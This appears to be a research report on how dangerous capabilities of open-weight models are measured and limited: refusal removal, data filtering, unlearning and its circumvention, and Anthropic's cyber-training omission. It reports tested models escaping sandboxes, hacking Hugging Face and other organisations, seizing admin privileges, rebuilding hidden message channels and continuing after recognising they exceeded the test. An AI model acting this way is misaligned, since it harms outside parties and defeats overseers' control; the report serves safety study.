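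For biology, the researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and general ability stayed intact. They then trained it to use a web browser and gave it further training on specialist biology data. This data included exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where the model trailed human experts the most. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from "capture the flag" competitions, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked as an agent with a command line and a browser, and the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions.

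| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Four biology tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
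| Five simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

The biology training raised scores considerably. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to removing refusals and adding a browser, so the released version already had much of this capability but did not show it. The model still fell short of human experts at correcting laboratory procedures.

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. It did not make the same cuts for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. When the researchers gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss, the two models did about equally well in biology. Halving some of the data therefore removed little or no capability that these tests could detect.

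Hacking performance improved only slightly, and the gain was within the margin of error. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser helped little, and the model did not try it in 74% of attempts. The model mostly failed for more general reasons, wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools, and giving up on promising approaches too early. Training on hacking puzzles did little to fix these faults.

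The researchers also tried fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. No method added more than four percentage points. However, they estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional set if it had 367 attempts per challenge. Someone searching published code for flaws at home could fail that many times, but an intruder on a live network would probably set off an alarm long before then.

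### The decision to release

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. It released gpt-oss but not the modified versions.

The conclusion that gpt-oss added little is fairly safe, because the researchers had not fine-tuned the rival open models and so the comparison probably exaggerates what it added. The conclusion that it stayed below High is weaker, because any effective method the team missed would put the true ceiling higher. Wallace and colleagues note that their training data was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, that their scaffolds were simple, and that they did not put back the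 documents OpenAI had filtered out. Most of their tests also measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

Even so, this was a much better basis for a decision than the usual practice. A month earlier, Dombrowski and colleagues had found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their open models for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed. Like any company testing its own product, OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, but it described its method in enough detail for others to criticize it.

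The verdict applied to one set of weights, tested with the elicitation methods of August 2025. The weights are still available, and anyone can apply newer scaffolds and training methods to them.

Other models have since done much better. In the 2025 study no model got through a simulated network without hints, but by July 2026 Kimi K3, an open model, had completed one without any special training by the testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a closed model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. Developers have worked hardest to remove the kind of general faults that held gpt-oss back, such as poor use of time and tools, because customers want agents that finish long jobs.

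A developer that wants to publish the weights of a strong model today will therefore find it harder to argue that the model would be harmless in an attacker's hands. It can still argue that others have already published something as dangerous, though Wallace and colleagues warned that small increments add up. They also thought that even small open models might reach High, and that developers would need ways to stop users from tuning models towards particular tasks.

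The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of international research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) with more than 100 contributors, recommends testing what a model can do after deliberate retraining before it is released. The recommendation covers cyber misuse and open-weight models generally. It is still just a recommendation, and tests on the scale of OpenAI's are expensive.

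### The same weights in two setups

Testers can underestimate a model even when no safeguards interfere. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored at best 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another.

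In the standard setup, which gave the lower score, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, adapted to the provider's features, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The next table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
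| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

At low effort, testing with only the standard setup would have given a score of 17.5% to a model capable of 98%. The adapted setup also cost less, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000 for the full test at maximum effort.

ARC Prize reasonably keeps the standard setup so that it can compare different companies' models on equal terms. But a safety case needs the higher score, because whoever holds the weights chooses the setup. Someone running a stolen or downloaded model can read all of its reasoning and keep it between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games, and the setup may matter less for other kinds of work. Still, the two scores differ enough to cast some doubt on any danger rating based on one scaffold, including OpenAI's rating of gpt-oss, which used simple tools.

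### What the tests can cost

To measure the most a model can do, testers have to run it with its safeguards off, and the model may then do more than they intended. In July 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, its latest public model, and a more capable internal prototype this way to test their hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Without being told to, the models escaped the test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and took the benchmark's solutions from a production database there.

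To estimate the models' maximum ability, OpenAI (2026) reduced their refusals on hacking tasks and ran the test without the classifiers that block high-risk hacking in its products. It also left off newer safeguards for models that work through long tasks. It kept one main limit, an isolated environment in which the models could do little on the network except install software packages.

That remaining limit was on the models' affordances, and they overcame it with the skill that the test was measuring. A model that is good at hacking may be able to break a restriction enforced by software, so a safety case that counts isolation as a separate layer of protection has to consider whether the model could defeat it.

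The damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. It recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. OpenAI later reported that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. The Center for AI Safety, citing an August talk by the company's researchers, reports that agents in separate hacking tests had been leaving each other messages since May. On 4 July the agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's systems, which alerted the company that they had gained administrative privileges. It revoked the privileges, fixed the system and continued training. Its response also removed the agents' message channel, but they built another within days.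 Records of their reasoning suggest that some recognised they were going beyond the test and continued anyway.

Other companies then checked their own records. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, Anthropic found that several Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments, some as early as April, and had hacked into three organisations. Meta found something similar. Both discoveries came only after OpenAI's disclosure, so there may well be other cases that nobody has looked for.

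If developers stopped testing without safeguards, they would know less about the weights they hold, and attackers would be just as free to remove the limits. But some safeguards interfere with the measurement more than others. A classifier that blocks an exploit lowers the score, while a monitor that only alerts a person doesn't affect the score until somebody intervenes, so testers could keep the monitor running throughout. OpenAI has said it needs stronger monitoring and containment during evaluations, and it accepted slower research in exchange for tighter controls on its systems.

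The test versions need protection too, because a thief who stole a helpful-only model would not have to remove any refusals. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype and barred its researchers from using it.

OpenAI also built a new test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond what it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement in the model's behavior, but GPT-6 Astra is also a much better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, and someone who held its weights could probably train away its restraint as easily as its refusals.

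## Leaving knowledge out of the training data: the Deep Ignorance models

OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data it used for gpt-oss and then could not detect any loss of skill. This is weak evidence about a more thorough cut, since a model may learn most of a subject from half of the writing on it. In the same month, August 2025, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of trying to remove nearly all the text on one dangerous subject and training models on the rest. The researchers worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

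The method, pretraining data filtering, removes documents on a chosen subject from the training data before training starts. Several large developers had mentioned doing this, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

### Building the filter

The researchers used what they call biothreat proxy knowledge in place of real weapons knowledge. It consists of facts that are harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous ones, including facts about the history of bioterrorism and the modified viruses that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells.

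A modern training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter had to use little computing power per document. A language model first compiled a list of keywords from about 24,000 documents on the proxy subjects. Documents with fewer than two of the keywords, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier then identified which of the rest were really about the proxy subjects. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power that went into training a model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

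The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained the baseline model on unfiltered data. For the strictest version, they removed every document that the keywords flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase to let harmless documents back in. In that phase, the keywords flagged 9.4% of documents and the classifier rejected only 5.0%, so nearly half of the documents the strict filter removed were probably harmless.

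### What the models knew afterwards

The usual test of proxy knowledge is a set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP-Bio. Each question has four answers, so guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them.

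On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On the cleaned-up multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the baseline but slightly higher than models with the best safeguard added after training.

Filtering did not noticeably lower the models' scores on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects, and the models kept their knowledge of school and college biology. But the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of these general tests because the questions overlapped too much with the material they had removed. A vaccine researcher would care most about those two subjects, so the tests don't show whether filtering harms the people it would affect most.

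The models were weak. The researchers trained them only until the baseline got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right, and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments.

### Why a missing skill resists better than a suppressed one

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text while leaving other processing alone. Earlier comparisons had rated circuit breaking the most resistant safeguard of its kind.

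Deep Ignorance then attacked the filtered models and the baseline by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the proxy subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few dozen or a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as those safeguards, and at the end of the attack they still had less knowledge of the proxy subjects than the baseline.

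A milder experiment gives the clearest explanation of this gap. The researchers fine-tuned the same models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more of the proxy knowledge than before. The Wikipedia text could not have taught that knowledge, so the models with circuit breaking must have had it in their weights all along, behind a safeguard so shallow that almost any further training disturbed it.

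Fine-tuning changes the weights a little at each step to reduce the model's errors on the new text. If the weights already encode a subject, a few steps can be enough for the model to use that knowledge in its answers again. Otherwise, the model has to learn the subject from the examples, which takes many more steps and requires examples that contain the knowledge. The password-locked models in the previous section are consistent with this, since one worked example was often enough to restore most of a skill that the weights already held.

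Filtering had a much smaller advantage in Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They tried to build models that know biology but not medicine, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They compared filtering with RMU, a leading unlearning method, on models of up to 1.8 billion weights. An attacker had to fine-tune on only 1.5 times as many tokens to undo the filtering of whole documents as to undo RMU.

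Rathi and Radford got a much better result by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. A cooking article may contain one sentence about food poisoning, and a document filter must keep or discard the whole article. Their filter hides only the medical words, so it can remove more medical content while losing less of everything else. Undoing it took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

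The "more than ten times" advantage reported in *Deep Ignorance* depends on how the developer filters the data and which safeguard filtering is compared with. Filtering did better in both studies.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

The most important limitation O'Brien and colleagues report is that a filtered model can still use the missing facts when somebody supplies them. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

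Circuit breaking was stronger on this test because it interferes with how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. The researchers therefore combined the two methods, which worked better overall than using either alone. The combination still failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

| What the attacker does | Models with filtered training data | Models with circuit breaking |
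|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | Little proxy knowledge | Little proxy knowledge |
| Fine-tunes on unrelated text | No change | The safeguard soon fails |
| Fine-tunes on proxy text | Slow, partial recovery | The safeguard fails early |
| Supplies the relevant text in the prompt | The model uses it | The model mostly fails to use it |
| Fine-tunes and supplies the text | The model uses it | The model uses it |

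*Deep Ignorance* (2025) plays down this weakness in a footnote, arguing that a model connected to a search engine adds little because the user could search without it. That was a reasonable view of a chatbot that repeats what it finds, but it is a poor description of an agent that searches for hours, compares sources and works out what to do next.

O'Brien now thinks the footnote was a mistake. In autumn 2026 he wrote that the study had been too optimistic and should have emphasized more that filtering isn't enough once attackers have the weights. As an example, he said that he knows how to program but still gets an enormous amount of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. He thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop a model both from learning the knowledge and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it, and that researchers don't yet know how to build one.

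For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the dangerous facts, keep them in a separate database, and connect the database only for users it trusts. Access to the facts would then be an affordance, which the company could change as easily as any other deployment limit. A thief who copied the weights would get a model without the database. For facts, this seems better than Anthropic's arrangement, in which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 hold the same knowledge and differ only in their filters. It would work less well for hacking if most of that skill can't be stored in a database.

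The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, rather than only leaving knowledge out, but this failed. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy tests, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology taught the models to guess better.

### Evo 2 and the price of undoing a filter

Developers of specialised biology models have relied on filtering more than anyone else. Evo 2 is a genome model, which learns from DNA sequences roughly as a language model learns from text, and anyone can download its weights. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data. Another team later fine-tuned it on viral genomes from the excluded group, which improved some abilities that could serve both medicine and misuse.

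That result is hard to interpret because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. The improved model might have recovered everything the filter removed, or only a small part. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also tests a version of Evo 2 before and after fine-tuning. It examines the model's internal activity as well as its outputs, which is sensible because outputs may not show everything a model has learned.

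Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison for a related kind of model in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. The broadest filter, which removed 4.8% of the data, made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins.

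Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. In the most expensive case, the rented computing time cost between $47 and $79. The same researchers estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data. This may be slightly too low, because one attack that they price at $50 achieved only a partial recovery in the original experiments. But an attacker who can run 10,000 steps of fine-tuning can easily run more, as O'Brien and colleagues also point out.

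These prices are surprisingly low for a safeguard that is supposed to be over ten times as strong as its rivals. The rivals cost so little to undo that a tenfold increase still leaves an attack within almost anyone's budget. In the first section's notation, filtering raised *R*, the cost of restoring a skill, from almost nothing to these prices, counting only computing power.

O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to become the main obstacle to restoring the missing knowledge. The WMDP question sets and their accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, though they cover only three fields and contain only harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge. Dangerous material would probably be harder to collect, and collecting it would require expert help. This obstacle hardly exists for viral proteins, because most of the sequences are public. Leaving knowledge out of the training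 data can therefore give much less protection when the missing material is easy to find elsewhere.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude from this that governments and scientific databases could make a filter more durable by controlling access to a fairly narrow set of data. Their models needed data from a given family of viruses to perform well on that family, and learned little from data on other families. They also acknowledge, in milder terms, that their filter would be almost worthless as a safeguard by itself.

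### Removing a skill after training

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run. Unlearning would be far more convenient because it works on a finished model, but fine-tuning quickly undoes most current unlearning methods. Some groups have therefore tried to build resistance to fine-tuning into the weights.

One such method, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing after it has been fine-tuned. Another, SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Both assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests what happens when the attacker doesn't fine-tune it.

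The researchers used two well-known attack techniques that require no further training. On one set of harmful requests, an 8-billion-weight model with SEAM complied 2% of the time before the attack and 73% afterwards. With TAR, compliance rose from 5% to 26%. On other tests, the SEAM model's compliance rose above 90%. The researchers counted a request as successful if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked, so these rates overstate the success of a single attempt, although ten well-chosen variants did nearly as well. They checked whether answers were harmful, but not whether they were correct.

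The attacks worked because the harmful knowledge from pretraining was still in the weights. A safeguard against fine-tuning blocks one way of reaching that knowledge and leaves others open. Kuo and colleagues propose a defence against their own technique, but it lowered success rates by only 10 to 20%.

A newer approach concentrates on how easily a model can learn something in future. Write *S* for the model's score at a forbidden skill. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* gives an upper limit on how much one small step of an attacker's fine-tuning can raise it. Leaving out a small correction, the limit is

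$$\Delta S \le \eta\, L\, \lVert g_S \rVert.$$

Here η is the step size and *L* is how sharply the score can change as the weights change. The last term, *g*<sub>S</sub>, is the part of the attacker's training signal that acts on the weights the skill depends on. Ordinary unlearning lowers *S* at release but does not specifically target *g*<sub>S</sub>, so the model may seem to lack the skill and still learn it quickly.

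The researchers showed this with a small model that had never seen a set of facts about certain authors. They used four unlearning methods to make it even less likely to produce such facts, then fine-tuned it on separate facts about the same authors. With NPO, one of the four methods, the model's score fell to 0.11 and rose to 0.33 after fine-tuning. With RMU, it fell to 0.03 and then rose to 0.26.

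Their own method finds the internal units that respond most when the model starts to learn the subject, and pushes them into a range where they pass on almost no training signal. Across several families of models, this resisted later fine-tuning better than the unlearning methods did. It is promising because a developer could in principle combine it with filtering. But it is new, and the researchers tested it against fine-tuning, whereas the attacks that defeated TAR and SEAM used no fine-tuning. They also do not count an attack as successful if it badly damages the model's ordinary abilities, though some attackers might accept that damage.

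The experiment also shows that a model can quickly learn facts that were left out of its training data. A short round of fine-tuning on about 160 of them taught the model a good deal. If a dangerous skill depends on a small number of facts, leaving them out will only briefly delay an attacker who has them.

### Will it work on larger models?

The largest model in these filtering experiments has 6.9 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The existing evidence on size is encouraging in one respect, because Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced ability in the unwanted subject more as their models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Maiwald and colleagues found the same with protein models. Their explanation is that unfiltered models improve at a subject as they get larger, while filtered models improve more slowly because they lack the data to learn it from.

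It is less clear how model size affects the work needed to undo the filter. Rathi and Radford's larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues' larger protein models needed more. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. For the protein models, the dollar cost of undoing the filter rose with size.

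If the cost kept rising in proportion to the number of weights, as it approximately did between the two largest protein models, undoing a filter in a model the size of K3 would cost very roughly $44,000 to $74,000 in computing. That would stop most individuals but not a company or a well-funded criminal group. This guess extends a trend in protein models by a factor of more than 900 and applies it to a language model, so the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. K3 also uses only some of its weights for each token, which would probably make the attack cheaper.

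A larger model might also work out what the filter removed, if it knows general chemistry and biology well enough to derive the missing facts. The small models hardly did this. Rathi and Radford's models kept nearly all of their biology but scored close to chance on medical exams, and Maiwald and colleagues saw little transfer between families of viruses. However, small models are bad at original reasoning of any kind, while today's best models can prove famous conjectures. The small-model results are therefore very weak evidence about whether a frontier model could fill the gap, and I know of no good reason to expect that it couldn't derive facts that follow from what it knows.

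### What filtering costs legitimate users

Rathi and Radford's token filter for medical content slightly reduced performance in biology, the closest subject, and did not affect more distant ones. This suggests that a filter's side effects are limited to closely related subjects. But the legitimate users of a dangerous subject often need the knowledge that the filter removes. If a developer removed virology, virologists would lose the most, and unlike the users whom Fable's classifiers blocked, they couldn't get the knowledge back by proving who they are.

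Some researchers worried that a model without dangerous knowledge couldn't recognise a dangerous question and refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training filtered models to refuse medical questions. Models trained with medical tokens removed refused these questions about twice as often as the baseline and still answered ordinary requests normally. Models trained with whole medical documents removed refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. Even the token-filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily teach them to answer questions on neurology but refuse those on infectious disease.

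Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that might reduce what legitimate users lose. During training, it confines knowledge of a subject to a small group of weights, which the developer can then delete. One training run produces a complete model for vetted users and one without that knowledge for everyone else. A company that did this could lose the public model's weights without releasing the skill, but it would still have to protect the complete model as carefully as Anthropic has to protect Mythos 5.

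### Skills that no set of documents contains

Filtering works less well for behaviour than for facts. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour, and O'Brien and colleagues found that this kind of filtering did not reliably help against fine-tuning either. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, while tendencies such as toxicity don't require precise knowledge. A developer can find and remove the documents that explain a laboratory technique but not every example of rudeness, and a model could probably work out how to be rude without examples.

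Deep Ignorance did not test planning, or the ability to notice an error and try something else. These skills seem even harder to filter than toxicity. People show them in programming forums, repair manuals, detective novels, chess commentary and the methods sections of scientific papers. A classifier would have no keywords to look for. If it did find all of this text, the developer would have to discard much of the training data that makes the model useful.

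Rathi and Radford's classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, as a proxy for the text they want to remove, which is text that makes a model better at medicine. They acknowledge that some text can improve an ability without containing any of the related knowledge. The proxy worked well for medicine, but there may be no knowledge for a classifier to find in the case of persistence. They also note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from short fragments scattered through them. If small fragments can teach part of a language, a filter that misses a small share of the relevant text may not achieve much.

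Agents also learn by practice, as the small AppWorld model did, and practice can correct faults like those that limited gpt-oss at hacking. No document filter would prevent this kind of learning.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest thing to a large-scale test of filtering out an agentic skill. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during training, and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, though the training did include security tasks. Moonshot filtered security content out of both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

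The cut described in the section on published weights prevented only about a sixth of the model's improvement over K3. Moonshot's test gave the model a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program with its protections switched on, and allowed three attempts at each flaw.

Filtering might still work for hacking despite this small effect, because Moonshot made its cut only after pretraining. K3.1 Pro started from the weights of K3, and as far as Moonshot has said, nobody filtered security text out of K3's pretraining data. The model may therefore have kept a great deal of ordinary knowledge about software flaws. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out their subject from the start of pretraining, so the two results aren't really comparable. A clean test would train two large models from scratch, one with no security text or tasks at any stage, and compare their hacking ability. It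 would be extremely expensive, and no developer has published one.

Moonshot may also have had a political reason to publicise the cut. About a week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for writing malware and finding software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Greater agentic skill also reduces the protection that filtering facts gives, except for facts that are hard to find anywhere. Someone who has the weights can give a filtered model a search engine and a long time limit. A model that plans well and persists can then collect the missing facts and use them in its prompt, as the *Deep Ignorance* models used the abstracts.

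A developer who wanted to keep an agentic skill out of the weights would probably have to do it through its choice of tasks and rewards in reinforcement learning, which determine what the model practises. Anthropic has tried this by leaving hacking tasks out of some models' training.

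## Leaving out training on hacking tasks: Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5

A developer that can't remove a skill from the training text can still avoid training the model on tasks that practise it. Anthropic tried this with hacking in three Opus models, the class below Mythos, between April and July 2026. It measured their hacking skill with the filters off and published the scores beside those of its Mythos models. No other large developer has published as much about this kind of limit, but Anthropic has disclosed little about how else the models differ.

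### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, the week after it announced Mythos Preview. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning it tried to lower hacking skill more than other skills. It didn't describe the method, which could have included leaving out hacking tasks, filtering text, or an unlearning step at the end. These differ greatly in how easily somebody could undo them. Opus 4.7 was also the first model on which Anthropic tried its new hacking filters.

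The experiment may have worked, at least for one release. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73%, against 74% for its predecessor Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. These scores come from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests of a new model). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, rose from 53.4% for Opus 4.6 to 64.3% for Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.7 did improve at building exploits for the Firefox browser. It got at least partway about twice as often as Opus 4.6, though it finished an exploit in only 1.2% of attempts.

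Anthropic took a simpler approach with Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 on 24 July. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company "intentionally avoided" training either model on cyber tasks. Anthropic similarly described Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model from June, as not optimised for hacking.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article, lists Opus 5's size, architecture, training data and training methods as unknown. It is also unclear what counted as a cyber task. Fixing a memory error is ordinary programming, but it trains much the same skills as looking for one to attack. Anthropic hasn't said whether it removed security writing from the pretraining text. Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026, so that text could include public descriptions of flaws that Mythos Preview had found by then.

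Both system cards list data generated by other models among the training material. If some of it came from a Mythos model working on code, part of that model's skill may have transferred, as in distillation. In the Opus 5 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, which is compatible with such a transfer.

### The tests

Anthropic switched off its safeguards for its own tests, so the scores describe what the weights can do.

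On ExploitBench, the Chrome test also used on Kimi K3, a model earns up to 16 "flags" for each of the 41 flaws as it gets closer to a complete exploit. Anthropic gave each model 410 attempts, five per flaw in each of two versions of the test. One version prompts the model to keep trying when it stops early.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test gives the model a starting point in fully patched open-source software and no hint about where a flaw might be. The model has to find a flaw and exploit it as far as it can. A simple crash scores 0.2, and taking control of what the program does next scores 1.0. The test covers about 830 starting points in 228 projects.

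The Firefox 147 test gives the model 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 found and Mozilla has since fixed. The model picks one that looks usable and tries to build an exploit from it. It gets half marks for partial control and full marks for a working exploit. The test leaves out some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so full marks don't mean the exploit would work against someone's browser.

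CyScenarioBench is Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks on simulated networks, which have monitoring that reacts and employees who vary in how careful they are. Anthropic ran nine of its challenges.

The last column of the table shows how far Opus 5 moved from Opus 4.8 towards Mythos 5:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{Opus 5} - \text{Opus 4.8}}{\text{Mythos 5} - \text{Opus 4.8}}.$$

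| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Firefox 147, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, share of flags | 40% | 70% | 78% | 79% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
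| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with full control | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

A fifth test, *ExploitGym*, draws on 898 flaws from real software, including the Linux kernel. The model gets a flaw and an input that triggers it, and must write code that reads a secret it shouldn't be able to reach. Anthropic ran 869 of these and published the results as a chart. With two hours per flaw, Opus 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 and came close to Mythos 5. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* that it fell behind Mythos 5 with six hours. The model under test also judged whether an exploit used the intended flaw, which is a weak check.

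The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated networks. It judged Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks that they already have access to. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the network that Kimi K3 got through once, in eight of ten attempts. On Doing Life, a similar network with basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, though on average it got less far than either Mythos model. Neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 has completed Cooling Tower, an industrial control system, which Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts.

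### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Opus 5 falls further behind Mythos 5 as tests come closer to requiring a finished exploit. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 finished an exploit in 221 of the 225 attempts where it made any progress. Opus 5 made progress nearly as often, in 218 attempts, but finished an exploit in only 131 of them.

Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different kinds of work. Suppose a program copies a user's text into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the text's length. A programmer can notice this by reading the code carefully, as programmers do whenever they hunt for bugs. An exploit has to use the mistake to take control of the program, usually in several steps, and modern software makes this harder by moving things around in memory and checking for tampering. Ordinary programming rarely requires writing exploits, so a model trained on it gets little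 practice at doing so.

The simulated networks fit this account too. Their weak points include outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who plans well and persists can get far through them without inventing a new exploit, and developers train those traits into any good agent.

The evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws is weaker than it looks. Only one of Anthropic's own tests, OSS-Fuzz, requires a model to find a flaw unaided. The others supply the flaw, the patch or the crash. Anthropic also cites partial scores on Firefox as evidence of this skill, but Opus 4.6 had already found the crashes used in that test.

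On OSS-Fuzz itself, where any crash counts, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 all scored between 76% and 80%. These scores may be close to the highest the test allows, in which case a harder test might separate the models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 hid a large difference in their ability to develop exploits because both models scored near the maximum on the tests used.

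### How much the omission explains

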